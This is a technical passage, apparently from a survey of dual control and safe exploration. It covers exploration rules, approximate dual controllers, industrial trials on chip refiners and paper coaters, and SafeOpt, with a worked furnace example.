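The simplest rule is to add random noise to the actions, as epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration do. Boltzmann exploration chooses each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value. *Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) points out that neither rule accounts for what the agent does not know.

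In the running example, a random input with mean 0 and variance 1 has about the same expected cost as a fixed probe of −1. But many random inputs are too small to reveal much about the gain, so the average variance left in the belief is 3.1, compared with 0.9 for the fixed probe. The noise also continues at full strength after the controller has learned the gain, unless a designer reduces it on a schedule.

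*Thompson sampling*, which dates from 1933, draws one model at random from the belief and acts as if it were true. Exploration fades on its own because the draws come closer together as the belief narrows. At the start of the running example, half of the resulting inputs exceed 0.47 in magnitude. About one draw in 40 gives a gain between −0.1 and 0.1, which leads to an input larger than 10 in magnitude. The expected cost is infinite because the gain can be arbitrarily close to zero. Limiting the input would make the expected cost finite, but the designer has to know what limit is safe.

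An *exploration bonus* is a reward added for taking actions about which the learner is uncertain. In *SOMBRL*, Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) plan with the mean of a learned model and add λ times the standard deviation of the model's prediction to each reward. They prove that, for a suitable λ and a bounded reward, every policy's planned return is, with high probability, at least as high as its true return. So the policy with the highest planned return either performs well or leads to states where the model was wrong, and data from those states correct the model.

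Researchers call this principle *optimism in the face of uncertainty*. Earlier optimistic methods searched all plausible models for the most favourable one. This search required one artificial input for each state variable and became impractical for large systems. Adding a bonus avoids it. Sukhija and colleagues prove that regret over N episodes grows more slowly than N. They also trained a radio-controlled car to perform a fast parking manoeuvre in 20 attempts.

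Their bonus is the negative of the penalty that *MOPO* uses on fixed data. In the running example, the certainty-equivalent input is −10. A penalty with λ = 0.063 changes it to 0, and a bonus with the same λ changes it to −20.

| Rule for the first input | Input | Expected x² after the step | Average variance of the belief about b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probe | −1 | 11.8 | 0.9 |
| Random noise of variance 1 | Usually between −2 and 2 | 12.0 | 3.1 |
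| Thompson sampling | Half are larger than 0.47 in size | Infinite | 3.4 |
| Certainty equivalence with a bonus, λ = 0.063 | −20 | 4,002 | 0.002 |

The example is an unfavorable test of the bonus because nothing limits the input, and the guarantee for *SOMBRL* does not cover a cost that can grow without bound. The example still shows that a bonus depends on the model's uncertainty and does not account for the harm an informative action may do.

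Bonuses based on *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty, have a firmer theoretical basis. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that certain bonuses of this kind respond to model uncertainty and not to random noise, and that they fall to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain. For the integrator, the information gain is ½·log(1 + s²u²), which does not depend on the horizon or the cost, so the bonus is the same with one step left as with a thousand.

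Policies that plan further ahead still have this limitation if their only goal is to gain information. Loxley and Sommer (2025), in *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration*, used reinforcement learning to find policies that gather information over many steps, and compared them with several *myopic* policies, which consider only the next step. Their method led to reliable estimates of the environment's dynamics, but it didn't have to balance learning against performing a task.

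In some systems an information bonus has no effect. *Active inference*, a theory that began in neuroscience, describes agents that choose actions partly for their "epistemic value", or what those actions will reveal. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that when this value is the same for every action, the control has no dual effect on the variance, and the agent behaves as a certainty-equivalent controller. Control theorists had reached an equivalent result about fifty years earlier.

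### When to explore and what to learn

Klenske and Hennig revived Bar-Shalom and Tse's dual control method, extended it to nonlinear models, and compared it with certainty equivalence, both with and without a bonus for reducing the variance of the parameters. They used an oracle that knew the true parameters as a benchmark for the lowest achievable cost. They ran each of four experiments 50 times.

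Klenske and Hennig's first experiment used a two-step integrator with a true gain of 2, while the controller's belief about the gain had mean 1 and variance 10. The exploration bonus barely moved the best input from the certainty-equivalent one, whereas the dual controller's cost curve was close to the exact curve, which they computed by sampling.

In the second experiment, a cart on a rail of unknown slope had to stand still for the first five steps. For the next five its position did not matter, and then it had to move to one side, back, to the other side and back, with heavy penalties for errors. The dual controller followed the best plan, which was to wait for those middle five steps, explore hard, and then use the results. The controller with the bonus explored from the start, when every movement was heavily penalized, because the bonus does not depend on the penalties at later steps.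 The certainty-equivalent controller had no reason to move until step 12, and its model was still bad then.

The third experiment had two unknown slope parameters, and the cart's route passed only through the region where one of them mattered. The bonus was the same for learning either parameter, so the controller with the bonus sometimes tried to learn the irrelevant one. The dual controller ignored that parameter because knowing it would not have reduced any later cost.

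In the fourth, the cart passed through the region of one parameter and then stayed in the region of the other. The model assumed that both parameters might drift, so the uncertainty about the region it had left kept growing. The controller with the bonus repeatedly drove the cart out of position to reduce that uncertainty. Its average cost was about fifty times that of the dual controller, which let the uncertainty grow because the knowledge was no longer useful.

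| Experiment | Oracle | Certainty equivalence | Certainty equivalence with bonus | Dual control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown gain, two steps | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Free interval for exploring | 1.75 | 2.49 | 2.64 | 1.96 |
| One irrelevant parameter | 7.15 | 15.72 | 20.88 | 14.33 |
| Drifting parameters | 0.66 | 1.76 | 84.91 | 1.62 |

In all four experiments, the controller with the bonus did worse than the one that never explored on purpose. A smaller weight on the bonus would have limited the damage, but no constant weight can make a controller wait for the free interval. Klenske and Hennig designed the problems to bring out differences between controllers, so the results do not show how often such differences arise in practice.

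The advantage of dual control over plain certainty equivalence was less consistent. In the experiment with the free interval, dual control closed about 70 per cent of the gap between certainty equivalence and the oracle. In the third and fourth experiments it closed less than 20 per cent, which suggests that much of the oracle's information was not worth the probing needed to learn it in a 20-step run.

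### Exploration aimed at the task

Recent work has tried to bring some of this selectivity to exploration in larger systems. In *Learning What Matters*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) start by observing that a robot's data reveal some physical parameters much better than others. When a four-legged robot behaves strangely on ice, for example, its data may not show whether the ice or a worn motor is responsible.

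The method first estimates the parameters by matching simulated movements to observed ones. It then computes the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how strongly a change in each parameter would alter the movements. It uses this matrix to select a small set of parameters that the data can determine separately, and it rewards the robot for learning these while reducing the influence of the rest. In tests on navigation and manipulation, selecting the parameters improved performance by 35 per cent, and suppressing the others improved it by 22 per cent.

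But the method selects the parameters that are easiest to learn, which may not be the ones the task depends on. In Klenske and Hennig's third experiment, the robot could have learned both slopes, but only one was useful. Yu and colleagues add an exploration reward with an adjustable weight to the task reward, so the task influences where the robot goes but does not determine the value of what it learns there.

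In *Beyond Asymptotics* (2025), the designer decides in advance how accurately each parameter must be estimated. The algorithm then computes an exploration input that guarantees this accuracy after a finite experiment, without repeated trials. The task affects the exploration input through the required accuracy, which the designer has to derive from the requirements of the controller that will use the model.

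A third approach puts the unknown quantity into the objective itself. *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026) deals with systems whose best operating point is unknown, like Feldbaum's furnace with its unknown best air supply. The controller tries to bring the output close to this unknown point. The expected squared distance from it is

(output − estimated best point)² + variance of the estimate

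The input affects the first term by moving the system and the second by changing what the controller learns from the next measurement. The controller therefore explores without a separate bonus whose weight a designer would have to choose. This works because the target is the unknown quantity, so uncertainty about it is part of the cost. An unknown gain affects the cost only through later decisions, so the controller has to plan those decisions to work out the value of learning the gain.

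Planning is still the obstacle in all but small problems. *Reinforcement Twinning via Twin-Calibrated Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) trains a controller alongside a simulated copy of the machine, a "digital twin", and uses each real trial to improve both. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) lets a robot explore only while it can remain safe and keep its mission cost within a budget, and does not use the value of information to decide whether to explore.

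## Approximate dual controllers and their use in industry

Planning every later decision takes too much computation for a controller that needs a new input every few seconds, so engineers looked for less demanding rules that still probe. Many of these rules add a probing feature to the cautious controller (Wittenmark, 2002, *Adaptive dual control*).

Control engineers divide approximate dual controllers into *implicit* and *explicit* ones, terms that Królikowski and Horla's *Dual Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Amplitude-Constrained Systems* takes from a 1985 paper by Bayard and Eslami. An implicit controller approximates the Bellman equation, and any probing results from that calculation, as in Bar-Shalom and Tse's method. An explicit controller probes because its designer has added a rule for it, which Ismail describes as "explicitly forcing the controller to do what the optimal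 controller does implicitly". *Sequential learning and control* (2023) calls the explicit methods heuristic and relates them to optimal experiment design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing informative experiments.

The terms "explicit" and "implicit" have different meanings for self-tuning regulators than for approximate dual controllers. An explicit self-tuner estimates a model of the process and derives the control law from it, while an implicit one estimates the coefficients of the control law directly.

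### Ways to keep a cautious controller learning

Ritschel lists the main explicit methods with their formulas. The simplest adds a test signal u_x to the cautious input u_c:

u = u_c + u_x

The test signal can be a pseudo-random binary sequence, which switches between two values in a random-looking pattern, or a signal an engineer designs beforehand. It prevents turn-off because it supplies information however small the cautious input becomes. But it keeps disturbing the system after the controller has learned the gain. If the integrator's gain is 2 and the controller knows it, a test signal of ±0.25 raises the average x² from 1 to 1.25.

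Królikowski and Horla tested a rule by Filatov and Unbehauen that avoids this by making the probe proportional to the total variance of the parameter estimates. With their proportionality constant of 0.2 and the integrator's initial variance of 10, the probe would start at 2 and shrink to 0.05 by the time the variance fell to 0.24.

A second method sets a floor u_l on the size of the input:

u = u_c if |u_c| ≥ u_l, and otherwise u = u_l · sign(u_c)

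With a floor of 0.25, each step adds at least 0.0625 to the reciprocal of the variance. If the gain drifts enough to add 0.05 to the variance at every step, the variance cannot settle above about 0.9, whereas under the plain cautious law it would climb past 10. Ritschel notes that the floor doesn't stop the cautious law from turning off, and only adds a disturbance when it does. Once the controller knows that the gain is 2, the floor matters only when the state is within half a unit of the target. In that case the floor raises the average x² by about 3 per cent, whereas the test signal of the same size raises it by 25 per cent.

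The floor takes its sign from the cautious input, which at the start of the running example is little better than a coin toss.

The third method puts a ceiling on the variance instead. While the variance s² is larger than the square of the estimated gain m, the controller must choose an input that reduces it to at most a fraction α of its present value. For the integrator this requires

u² ≥ (1/α − 1) / s²

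With α at one half and a variance of 10, the input must have a magnitude of at least 0.32. The required input grows as the variance falls, so a controller whose gain estimate stayed at 0.1 would need an input of about 7 by the tenth step. If the gain is 0.1, that input produces a movement of only 0.7. If the gain is really 2, the estimate soon rises and the rule becomes less strict.

### Adding information to the cost

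Instead of limiting the input or the variance, a designer can include the variance in the cost. Wittenmark's *active suboptimal dual controller* minimises

E[x′²] + λ·s′²

where x′ is the next state, s′² is the variance that will remain after the next observation, and λ is a weight that the designer picks. The extra term has to depend on the input about to be chosen, as Wittenmark notes, and on the quality of the estimates. A penalty on the present variance would add the same amount to every choice and so change nothing.

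For the integrator, the added term is λ·s²/(1 + s²u²), which is largest when the input is zero. If the estimated gain is zero, the controller probes only when λ·s² is greater than 1, so it stops probing as the variance falls. A λ of about 0.14 gives the exact answer to the two-step problem, an input of size 0.14. A longer horizon needs a larger λ, but the formula doesn't determine how much larger. It also gives information the same weight at the last step as at the first.

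Milito and colleagues published another version in 1982, based on the *innovation*, the difference between the observed output and the predicted one. Their controller subtracts λ times the expected squared innovation from the cost, so it has some incentive to choose inputs whose results it can't predict. For the integrator the resulting law is

u = −m·x / (m² + (1 − λ)·s²)

A λ of 0 gives the cautious law and a λ of 1 gives certainty equivalence. The formula takes as little computation as either, but the input depends heavily on λ. In the running example, the input is −0.10 for λ = 0.9, −0.48 for 0.98, −0.91 for 0.99 and −10 for 1. The law also gives an input of zero whenever the estimated gain is exactly zero, so it can still turn off.

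Wittenmark's cost has no such formula for its minimum, and Ritschel warns that costs of this kind can have several local minima. One remedy is to expand the information term in a series around a nominal input u₀ and keep the terms up to the square:

f(u) ≈ f(u₀) + f′(u₀)·(u − u₀) + ½·f″(u₀)·(u − u₀)²

The whole cost is then quadratic in u, and its minimum can be found in one line of algebra. With λ = 1 in the running example, the exact minimum is at −0.469, and an expansion around −0.5 gives −0.467. An expansion around zero fails because the approximate cost curves downwards and has no minimum. Bar-Shalom and Tse also used a series expansion, but they expanded the whole future cost around a planned path, so their method is classed as implicit.

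| Rule | Setting | First input | Expected x² after the step | Variance of the belief about b afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious law | None | −0.01 | 2.00 | 9.99 |
| Test signal | ±0.25 | −0.26 or 0.24 | 2.62 | 6.16 on average |
| Floor on the input | 0.25 | −0.25 | 2.58 | 6.15 |
| Ceiling on the variance | Halve it each step | −0.32 | 2.94 | 5.00 |
| Variance in the cost | λ = 1 | −0.47 | 4.10 | 3.13 |
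| Innovation in the cost | λ = 0.98 | −0.48 | 4.17 | 3.06 |
| Probe proportional to the variance | 0.2 | −2.01 | 42.0 | 0.24 |

All these rules raise the expected x² by the same amount for the same gain in information, because the input alone determines both the expected x² and the variance. They differ in how the input changes as the controller learns.

### How the approximations compare

In *Analysis of Approximations to Dual Control* (1999), Lindoff, Holst and Wittenmark reformulated the dual control problem to see what each approximation changes, then simulated simple and more complicated time-varying systems. They concluded that a successful approximation must account for how the parameters will change in future. Ismail reports that Wittenmark's controller came close to the optimal one on low-order systems and did worse on complex ones. The controller's cost approximates the exact two-step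 cost well only when the process is simple and other conditions hold.

In 2007, Królikowski and Horla compared dual controllers with certainty equivalence on a second-order system whose input had a set limit. The output had to follow a square wave between −3 and 3, which requires an input of at least 0.2. They tried limits from 0.2 to 2. Each run lasted 1,000 steps and started with parameter estimates at half the true values.

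Certainty equivalence and all but one of the other controllers performed about equally well, and the differences shrank as the input limit tightened. The exception, which planned two steps ahead and then clipped its input to the limit, performed worse over part of the range when the limit was loosened. Replacing the clipping with an exact solution of the constrained two-step problem made the results much worse. The innovation method did well but was quite sensitive to λ, as the running example suggests.

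The test gave probing little advantage. The square wave kept moving the system, so every controller received informative data without having to probe for it, and the initial estimates already had the right signs. Many factory processes are similar, though, and a dual controller offers little benefit in them.

### Self-tuning regulators in industry

By 1974 self-tuning regulators, which are certainty-equivalent and don't probe, were controlling several real processes. Åström lists applications in the paper industry and on an ore crusher, an enthalpy exchanger (which transfers heat and moisture between air streams) and a supertanker's autopilot. The crusher was in Kiruna, in northern Sweden, and researchers in Lund, 1,400 kilometres away, supervised it by telephone through a home-made modem. According to Åström's 2018 lecture slides, the regulator took a measurement every 20 seconds and raised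 the crusher's power from 170 to 200 kilowatts.

Before these regulators, an engineer who wanted a minimum-variance controller for a paper machine had to run experiments on it, fit a model and design the control law, which took time and skilled staff. The self-tuner did the fitting and design automatically, in about 35 lines of code. Engineers still had to choose the sampling interval, the size of the model and how quickly the estimator should discount old data, but Åström found these choices easy in many cases.

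Lower variation could save a paper mill money. Suppose customers reject paper with more than 8 per cent moisture, and the moisture varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A mill that accepts exceeding the limit in about one measurement in 40 has to aim for 7 per cent. If better control halves the standard deviation, the mill can aim for 7.5 per cent and spend less on drying.

### Trials on a wood-chip refiner

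Few industrial reports describe dual controllers. The best documented examples come from the pulp and paper industry, where some process gains change sign. In a chip refiner, the gain changes sign when the pulp pad between the plates collapses. A controller with a fixed gain then keeps closing the plates until they can touch, which damages them and stops production.

Guy Dumont's first attempt in the 1980s used a self-tuning regulator with extra rules for opening the plates after a collapse. It had some success on an industrial refiner but wasn't reliable enough to run unsupervised, mainly because the estimator could not be set to follow both slow wear and sudden collapses. *Wood Chip Refiner Control* (Dumont and Åström, 1988) then tried dual control in simulation, with cost functions designed for this process instead of the usual quadratic one.

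Bruce Allison's thesis *Dual adaptive control of chip refiner motor load* (1994) extended this work to a real machine. It combined a constrained certainty-equivalent controller with a cost term that rewarded probing. There was no general method for designing dual controllers, so much of the work was adapting existing approximations to delays and correlated disturbances. The estimator ran several models at once to catch both drifts and jumps in the gain.

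Allison and colleagues (1995) describe trials of a dual controller on an industrial refiner in *Dual Adaptive-Control of Chip Refiner Motor Load*. They report that its probing helped significantly in identifying gain changes and helped prevent turn-off. They judged the controller worth the extra effort, but thought a more conventional estimator might have done as well as theirs. The controller also relied on simple hand-written rules. Recording the maximum load at the first collapse and keeping the set point below it could improve performance. Ismail believed this work was the first application of dual control to process control.

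Ismail wanted to do without the hand-written rules. His refiner controller minimises

E[(load − set point)²] + 12·E[e^b]·e^(−u) + 100·(future variance of b)

where b is the gain, normally negative, and a negative input u closes the plates. The last term encourages probing, and the middle term makes closing the plates expensive when the gain may be near zero or positive. The controller therefore probes mostly by opening the plates, which is the safe direction. In simulation it held the load as close as it could to a set point beyond the refiner's maximum without causing a collapse. It failed to prevent a collapse in another run but recovered without help. Ismail noted that guaranteed prevention would need hard limits on the gap and the set point, and that these would have to be conservative because the point of collapse moves. He could not find a mill willing to test the controller, for economic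 reasons.

### Trials on a paper coater

Ismail tested a related controller on a blade coater at a Scottish mill, working with the supplier Honeywell-Measurex. The coater produced about 15 tonnes of paper an hour. A row of 35 actuators, 10 centimetres apart, pressed on the blade to even out the coating across the sheet, and a scanning sensor measured the result every 12 seconds.

The dual controller used Wittenmark's variance term for each actuator's gain and a series expansion to obtain an explicit control law. A small optimisation then kept the blade within its bending limits. Ismail checked the controller's gain estimates against *bump tests*, in which engineers move individual actuators with the control loop open and record the effect. At three positions the estimates were −0.001, −0.002 and −0.003, compared with −0.001, −0.002 and −0.002 from the bump tests.

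Mills measure unevenness as twice the standard deviation of the coating weight across the sheet. In the first trial, the standard controller had shut off, as it did whenever the loop became unstable, and unevenness under manual control averaged 0.3 grams per square metre. The dual controller quickly cut this by about half. In a later trial, an operator had brought the unevenness down to about 0.6 grams per square metre by hand, and the dual controller then reduced it by more than 60 per cent.

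When the standard controller was working normally, however, the dual controller made no significant difference. The standard controller was achieving about 0.26, and Ismail estimated from the noise that no controller could do better than 0.19.

Only one run gives direct evidence of what probing contributed. Partway through it, Ismail raised the weight on the variance term from 5,000 to 10,000. The controller probed more and the unevenness fell, because better estimates at the edge of the sheet let it correct an error there. Raising the weight to 20,000 in the next trial brought no improvement. Ismail didn't run the same controller without the variance term, so the trials don't show how much of the benefit over manual control came from probing rather than from having an adaptive controller that stayed on.

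In one trial, control got much worse as the blade's gain drifted from negative to positive and came near zero, where moving the actuators has almost no effect. In another trial, the controller started with the wrong signs for the gains and corrected them within a few scans. The mill's crew asked to keep the controller, and it ran for about two months before the mill suspended it for lack of technical support and tuning guidelines.

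### Why industry made little use of dual control

Computing time was an obvious obstacle in the 1970s. According to Åström, an approximate dual controller needed 45 seconds on a Univac 1108, a large mainframe, for test problems such as intercepting a target and making a soft landing. That was a lot of computing for an industrial loop like the ore crusher's, which needed a new input every 20 seconds.

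This explains why industry ignored implicit methods, but not why it ignored explicit ones. The innovation law takes no more arithmetic than the cautious law, and Ismail's controller handled 35 actuators on a PC with time to spare between scans. Wonham doubted that subtler control logic improves much on tight feedback. That is a better explanation for processes with a steady gain, and the second coater trial supports it.

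Simpler regulators also covered most of the need. Many process engineers told Åström that ordinary PID regulators, which act on the present error, its running total and its rate of change, solved 60 to 70 per cent of industrial control problems well enough. He didn't dispute the figure but argued that more complex control would pay for important quality variables. According to Ismail, Wittenmark saw a need for dual control in two situations:

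- The horizon is short and the initial estimates are poor, as in controlling a patient's blood pressure after surgery. The whole task takes fewer than 200 samples, and patients differ widely in their sensitivity to the drug.
- The parameters change quickly and may change sign, as in bioreactors and chip refiners.

These are a small share of industrial processes, and even for them a simpler method can compete. Owen and colleagues fitted a refiner with a fixed PI regulator (a PID without the rate term), a small injected test signal and a statistical check for a change of sign. When the check detected a change, the system switched off the regulator and opened the plates by a set amount.

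Industry did accept one form of probing, the relay auto-tuner. It briefly switches the input back and forth to make the process oscillate, then sets the PID coefficients from the size and period of the oscillation. Åström counts more than 100,000 controllers tuned this way. The experiment ends before normal regulation begins, so it needs neither a weight on information nor a specialist to maintain it, whereas the coater's controller stopped running because it needed both.

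### What cheaper computing changed

Much faster computers have not made the exact solution practical. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Dual Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes it as feasible only for problems with very small, discrete sets of states and actions. *Dual MPC for Active Learning of Nonparametric Uncertainties* (2025), citing a 2018 survey of the field, calls the Bellman equation generally intractable in practice.

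Faster computers have made it possible to run better approximations between measurements. *Perspective view of autonomous control in unknown environment* (2022) describes replacing the infinite-horizon problem with a finite-horizon one and solving that online. Model predictive control suits this approach because it already solves a finite planning problem at every step. In *Model Predictive Control with Active Learning under Model Uncertainty*, Heirung, Paulson and colleagues argue for adding probing, since data from normal operation are often less informative. *Dual adaptive model predictive control* (2017) calculates how a sequence of planned inputs will change future parameter errors, which turns the stochastic problem into an equivalent deterministic one.

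Arcari and colleagues, in *Dual Stochastic MPC for Systems with Parametric and Structural Uncertainty*, split the planning horizon in two. In the first part, the controller plans over a tree of possible observations and works out what it would learn along each branch. In the second part, it assumes no further learning and plans a fixed sequence of inputs for each branch. With two candidate models and three possible readings per step, the tree has 216 branches after three steps and about 60 million after ten, so the first part has to be short. This controller can find a worthwhile probe if the benefit arrives within the horizon, but it ignores anything it could learn after the first few steps.

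The change is harder to see in industry. *Dual Control of Exploration and Exploitation for Auto-Optimization Control With Active Learning* (2024) presents a method that outperformed existing ones in simulation at keeping a power source at its best operating point. It leaves widespread adoption to future work. Research continues, and *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) cites a new survey of exploration and exploitation in linear systems, due in an annual review dated 2027.

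The stochastic theory is also not robust to errors in its structural assumptions, a weakness that Rantzer lists beside complexity in *Dual Control* and that more computing power does not fix. A dual controller calculates the value and risk of each probe from its own model, so both figures can be wrong if the real system has a delay or nonlinearity that the model leaves out. Rantzer's alternative is to treat the unmodelled part as an adversary and design for the worst case.

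## Safe exploration with constraints and confidence bounds

A dual controller weighs the harm a probe may do against the value of its information, so a valuable enough measurement can justify almost any risk. Most research on safe exploration in reinforcement learning starts from a safety limit instead. The learner first rules out actions that might break the limit, then looks for useful experiments among the rest.

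### States without a way back

Exploration methods in reinforcement learning usually assume that the environment is *ergodic*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. A learner can then eventually undo any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, pointed out that physical machines rarely satisfy this assumption. A robot helicopter, for example, can't recover from a crash on its own. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that researchers in safe reinforcement learning often call unrecoverable states "fatal".

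Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return to a home state. The designer chooses this state and a safety level δ. A policy is δ-safe if, when someone recalls the learner at a random time, a single return policy would bring it home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about its environment.

Moldovan and Abbeel give counter-examples to three simpler definitions of safety. Labelling individual states or actions as safe ignores how risk accumulates. A path with a 1 per cent chance of a fall may be acceptable once, but a robot that uses it 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of falling. Knowing that some way back exists is also not enough. A rover in a crater with two ramps, one blocked by rocks, may pick the wrong ramp and get stuck.

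Planning with the average of the plausible models also fails. Suppose a door either always opens or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push opens the door half the time, so ten pushes would almost certainly succeed, but the real chance is still 50 per cent. Rathouský criticised cautious control for the same error, because it treats a fixed unknown gain as if it changed at every step.

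Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use the averaged model but subtract a penalty for uncertainty about each transition, which gives a lower bound on the probability of return. Any policy whose lower bound is high enough is safe, but some safe policies have bounds that are too low. In their grid-world examples, the penalty doubled the estimated chance of failure.

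They also simulated a rover exploring 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. Without a safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, and the entropy of its height map (a measure of its uncertainty about the terrain) fell by only 3,214. With a required return probability of 0.98, the entropy fell by 7,680, and with 0.70 it fell by 35,975. Both constraints improved exploration because a trapped rover learns little more, but the stricter one kept the rover from much of the terrain. A constraint based only on the averaged model did as badly as no constraint.

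Four years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* listed several routes to safe exploration. Designers can penalise rare disasters more heavily, train on demonstrations, or do most of the exploring in a simulator. They can also let the agent act freely within a region where even the worst action is recoverable, or allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover. A human can also check risky actions, but the agent may act too often or too fast for a human to keep up, so it must judge well when to ask. Researchers have since developed algorithms with proofs for the last three routes.

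### Separating the limit from the reward

A *constrained Markov decision process* has a reward r and a separate cost c for harm, such as 1 for each collision. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the problem as

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ·r ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ·c ] ≤ d

where γ is the discount factor and d is a budget for harm that the designer sets. In safe exploration, the budget applies in every episode.

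Feldbaum's formulation minimizes a single expected cost, so a designer has to measure harm in the same units as everything else. Suppose a delivery robot can take a short route in 10 minutes with a 1 per cent chance of falling down the stairs, or a long route in 15 minutes with no risk of falling. If the designer counts a fall as 1,000 minutes, the short route averages 20 minutes and the robot takes the long one. When building work slows the long route to 25 minutes, the robot switches to the short route and falls on average once every 100 trips. If the designer instead limits falls to an average of one per 1,000 trips, the robot can use the short route on at most one trip in ten, however slow the long one becomes.

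In each of these situations, the penalty that matches the limit is the one that makes the robot indifferent between the routes. It is 500 minutes before the building work and 1,500 minutes after it. The right penalty depends on the environment, which a learner does not yet know, but the designer can set the limit in advance.

The budget in this formulation limits only the average cost. With a cost of 1 per crash and d = 0.1, a policy can crash in one episode out of ten and still satisfy the constraint. Discounting weakens the limit further, since with γ = 0.99 a crash at step 100 counts as 0.37 of a crash at the start. Stricter versions limit the probability of ever leaving a safe region, or forbid leaving it.

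### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, studied a simpler problem in which the learner repeatedly picks a setting x, such as a pattern of electrical stimulation for a patient with a spinal injury. Each trial gives a noisy measurement of the setting's value f(x), which must never be below a threshold h. A trial does not change the conditions of the next, so the learner cannot get trapped.

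Their algorithm, SafeOpt, needs three things in advance: at least one setting known to be safe, a Gaussian process that describes how smooth f is likely to be, and a *Lipschitz constant* L, which is an upper limit on how fast f can change with x. Each round then has five steps:

1. Compute a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x) on the value of each setting from the Gaussian process. These are the predicted mean minus and plus a multiple of the standard deviation. SafeOpt keeps the tightest bounds found so far.
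2. Certify every setting x′ for which some already certified x satisfies l(x) − L·|x − x′| ≥ h. The certified settings form the *safe set*.
3. Find the *expanders*, which are the certified settings that would certify at least one new setting if their true value were as high as u(x).
4. Find the *potential maximisers*, which are the certified settings whose upper bound is at least as high as the best lower bound.
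5. Try whichever expander or potential maximiser has the widest gap between its bounds.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and SafeOpt finds a setting within ε of the best one it can certify as safe, working step by step from the initial safe settings. The bound on the number of trials grows somewhat faster than 1/ε², so halving the tolerated error ε at least quadruples it.

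### A furnace with ten settings

Feldbaum's furnace with its unknown best air supply makes a convenient example. Let the air valve have settings 1 to 10, and let the heat output be

f(x) = 80 − (x − 6)²

which the algorithm does not know. The output must not fall below 60, so setting 1, with an output of 55, is unsafe and the others are safe. The operator knows that setting 4 is safe and assumes that neighbouring settings differ by at most 12 units. The true maximum difference is 9.

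The Gaussian process has a prior mean of 70, a standard deviation of 15 and a length scale of 3 settings, which is roughly the distance over which outputs stay similar. The bounds are 2 standard deviations either side of the mean. Measurement noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, but for simplicity each reading in this example equals the true output.

A reading of 76 at setting 4 gives bounds of 75.0 and 77.0. The output can drop by at most 12 from one setting to the next, so it is at least 63 at settings 3 and 5, and SafeOpt certifies both. Two steps away the guaranteed output is only 51, so SafeOpt does not yet allow settings 2 and 6. Settings 3 and 5 are equally uncertain. Suppose the algorithm tries 5 and reads 79. The lower bound there becomes 78.0, which guarantees an output of at least 66 at setting 6, so SafeOpt certifies that setting too.

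| Certified setting | Lower bound | Upper bound | Might be the best | Might certify a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68.0 | 77.6 | No | Yes, setting 2 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 77.0 | No | No |
| 5 | 78.0 | 80.0 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 75.9 | 85.5 | Yes | Yes, settings 7 and 8 |

Settings 3 and 6 have the widest gaps, so SafeOpt tries one of them next. Setting 3 cannot be the best, but a trial there might show that setting 2 is safe. A greedy algorithm that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound would choose 6 and ignore 3. In Sui and colleagues' simulations, such a greedy variant sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it did not test poor settings at the edge of the safe set.

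SafeOpt then certifies settings 3 to 9 and identifies 6 as the best. It never certifies 2 or 10, although each has a safe output of 64. Their certified neighbours have an output of 71, which guarantees only 71 − 12 = 59 for settings 2 and 10, below the safety threshold.

Sui and colleagues also tested SafeOpt on film ratings from 943 users and on measurements of muscle activity in rats with spinal injuries. SafeOpt very rarely made an unsafe choice, while a standard optimistic algorithm soon made one.

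### When the smoothness assumption is wrong

The guarantee is only as good as the assumed Lipschitz constant. In the furnace example, changing that one number has these effects:

| Assumed maximum difference between neighbours | Certified after the first reading | Certified in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 to 7 | Includes the unsafe setting 1 from the start |
| 9 (exact) | 3 to 5 | 2 to 10, which are all the safe settings |
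| 12 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 9 |
| 17 | 4 | 4 |

The algorithm learns less or nothing if the estimate is too high, and it can be dangerous if the estimate is too low. With a constant of 4, settings 1 and 7 are the most uncertain certified settings after the first reading, so the algorithm may well try setting 1 next.

Sui and colleagues note that SafeOpt can also certify settings from the lower bounds of the Gaussian process, without a Lipschitz constant. Safety then depends on the length scale. If the operator sets it to 6 instead of 3, the lower bound at setting 1 after the first reading is 61.2, and the algorithm certifies that setting, although its true output is 55.

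The proof also requires a bound B on how irregular f may be, measured by the Gaussian process's RKHS norm. *PACSBO* (2024) points out that too high a value makes exploration overly conservative and too low a value may make it unsafe. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), engineers cannot currently derive B from the knowledge they usually have, and experiments show that an invalid value leads to significant safety violations. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) notes that an arbitrary value carries no formal guarantee.

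Even a correct B does not make the theory easy to use. Sui and colleagues' proof sets the width of the bounds, in standard deviations, to the square root of

β = 2B + 300·γₜ·log³(t/δ)

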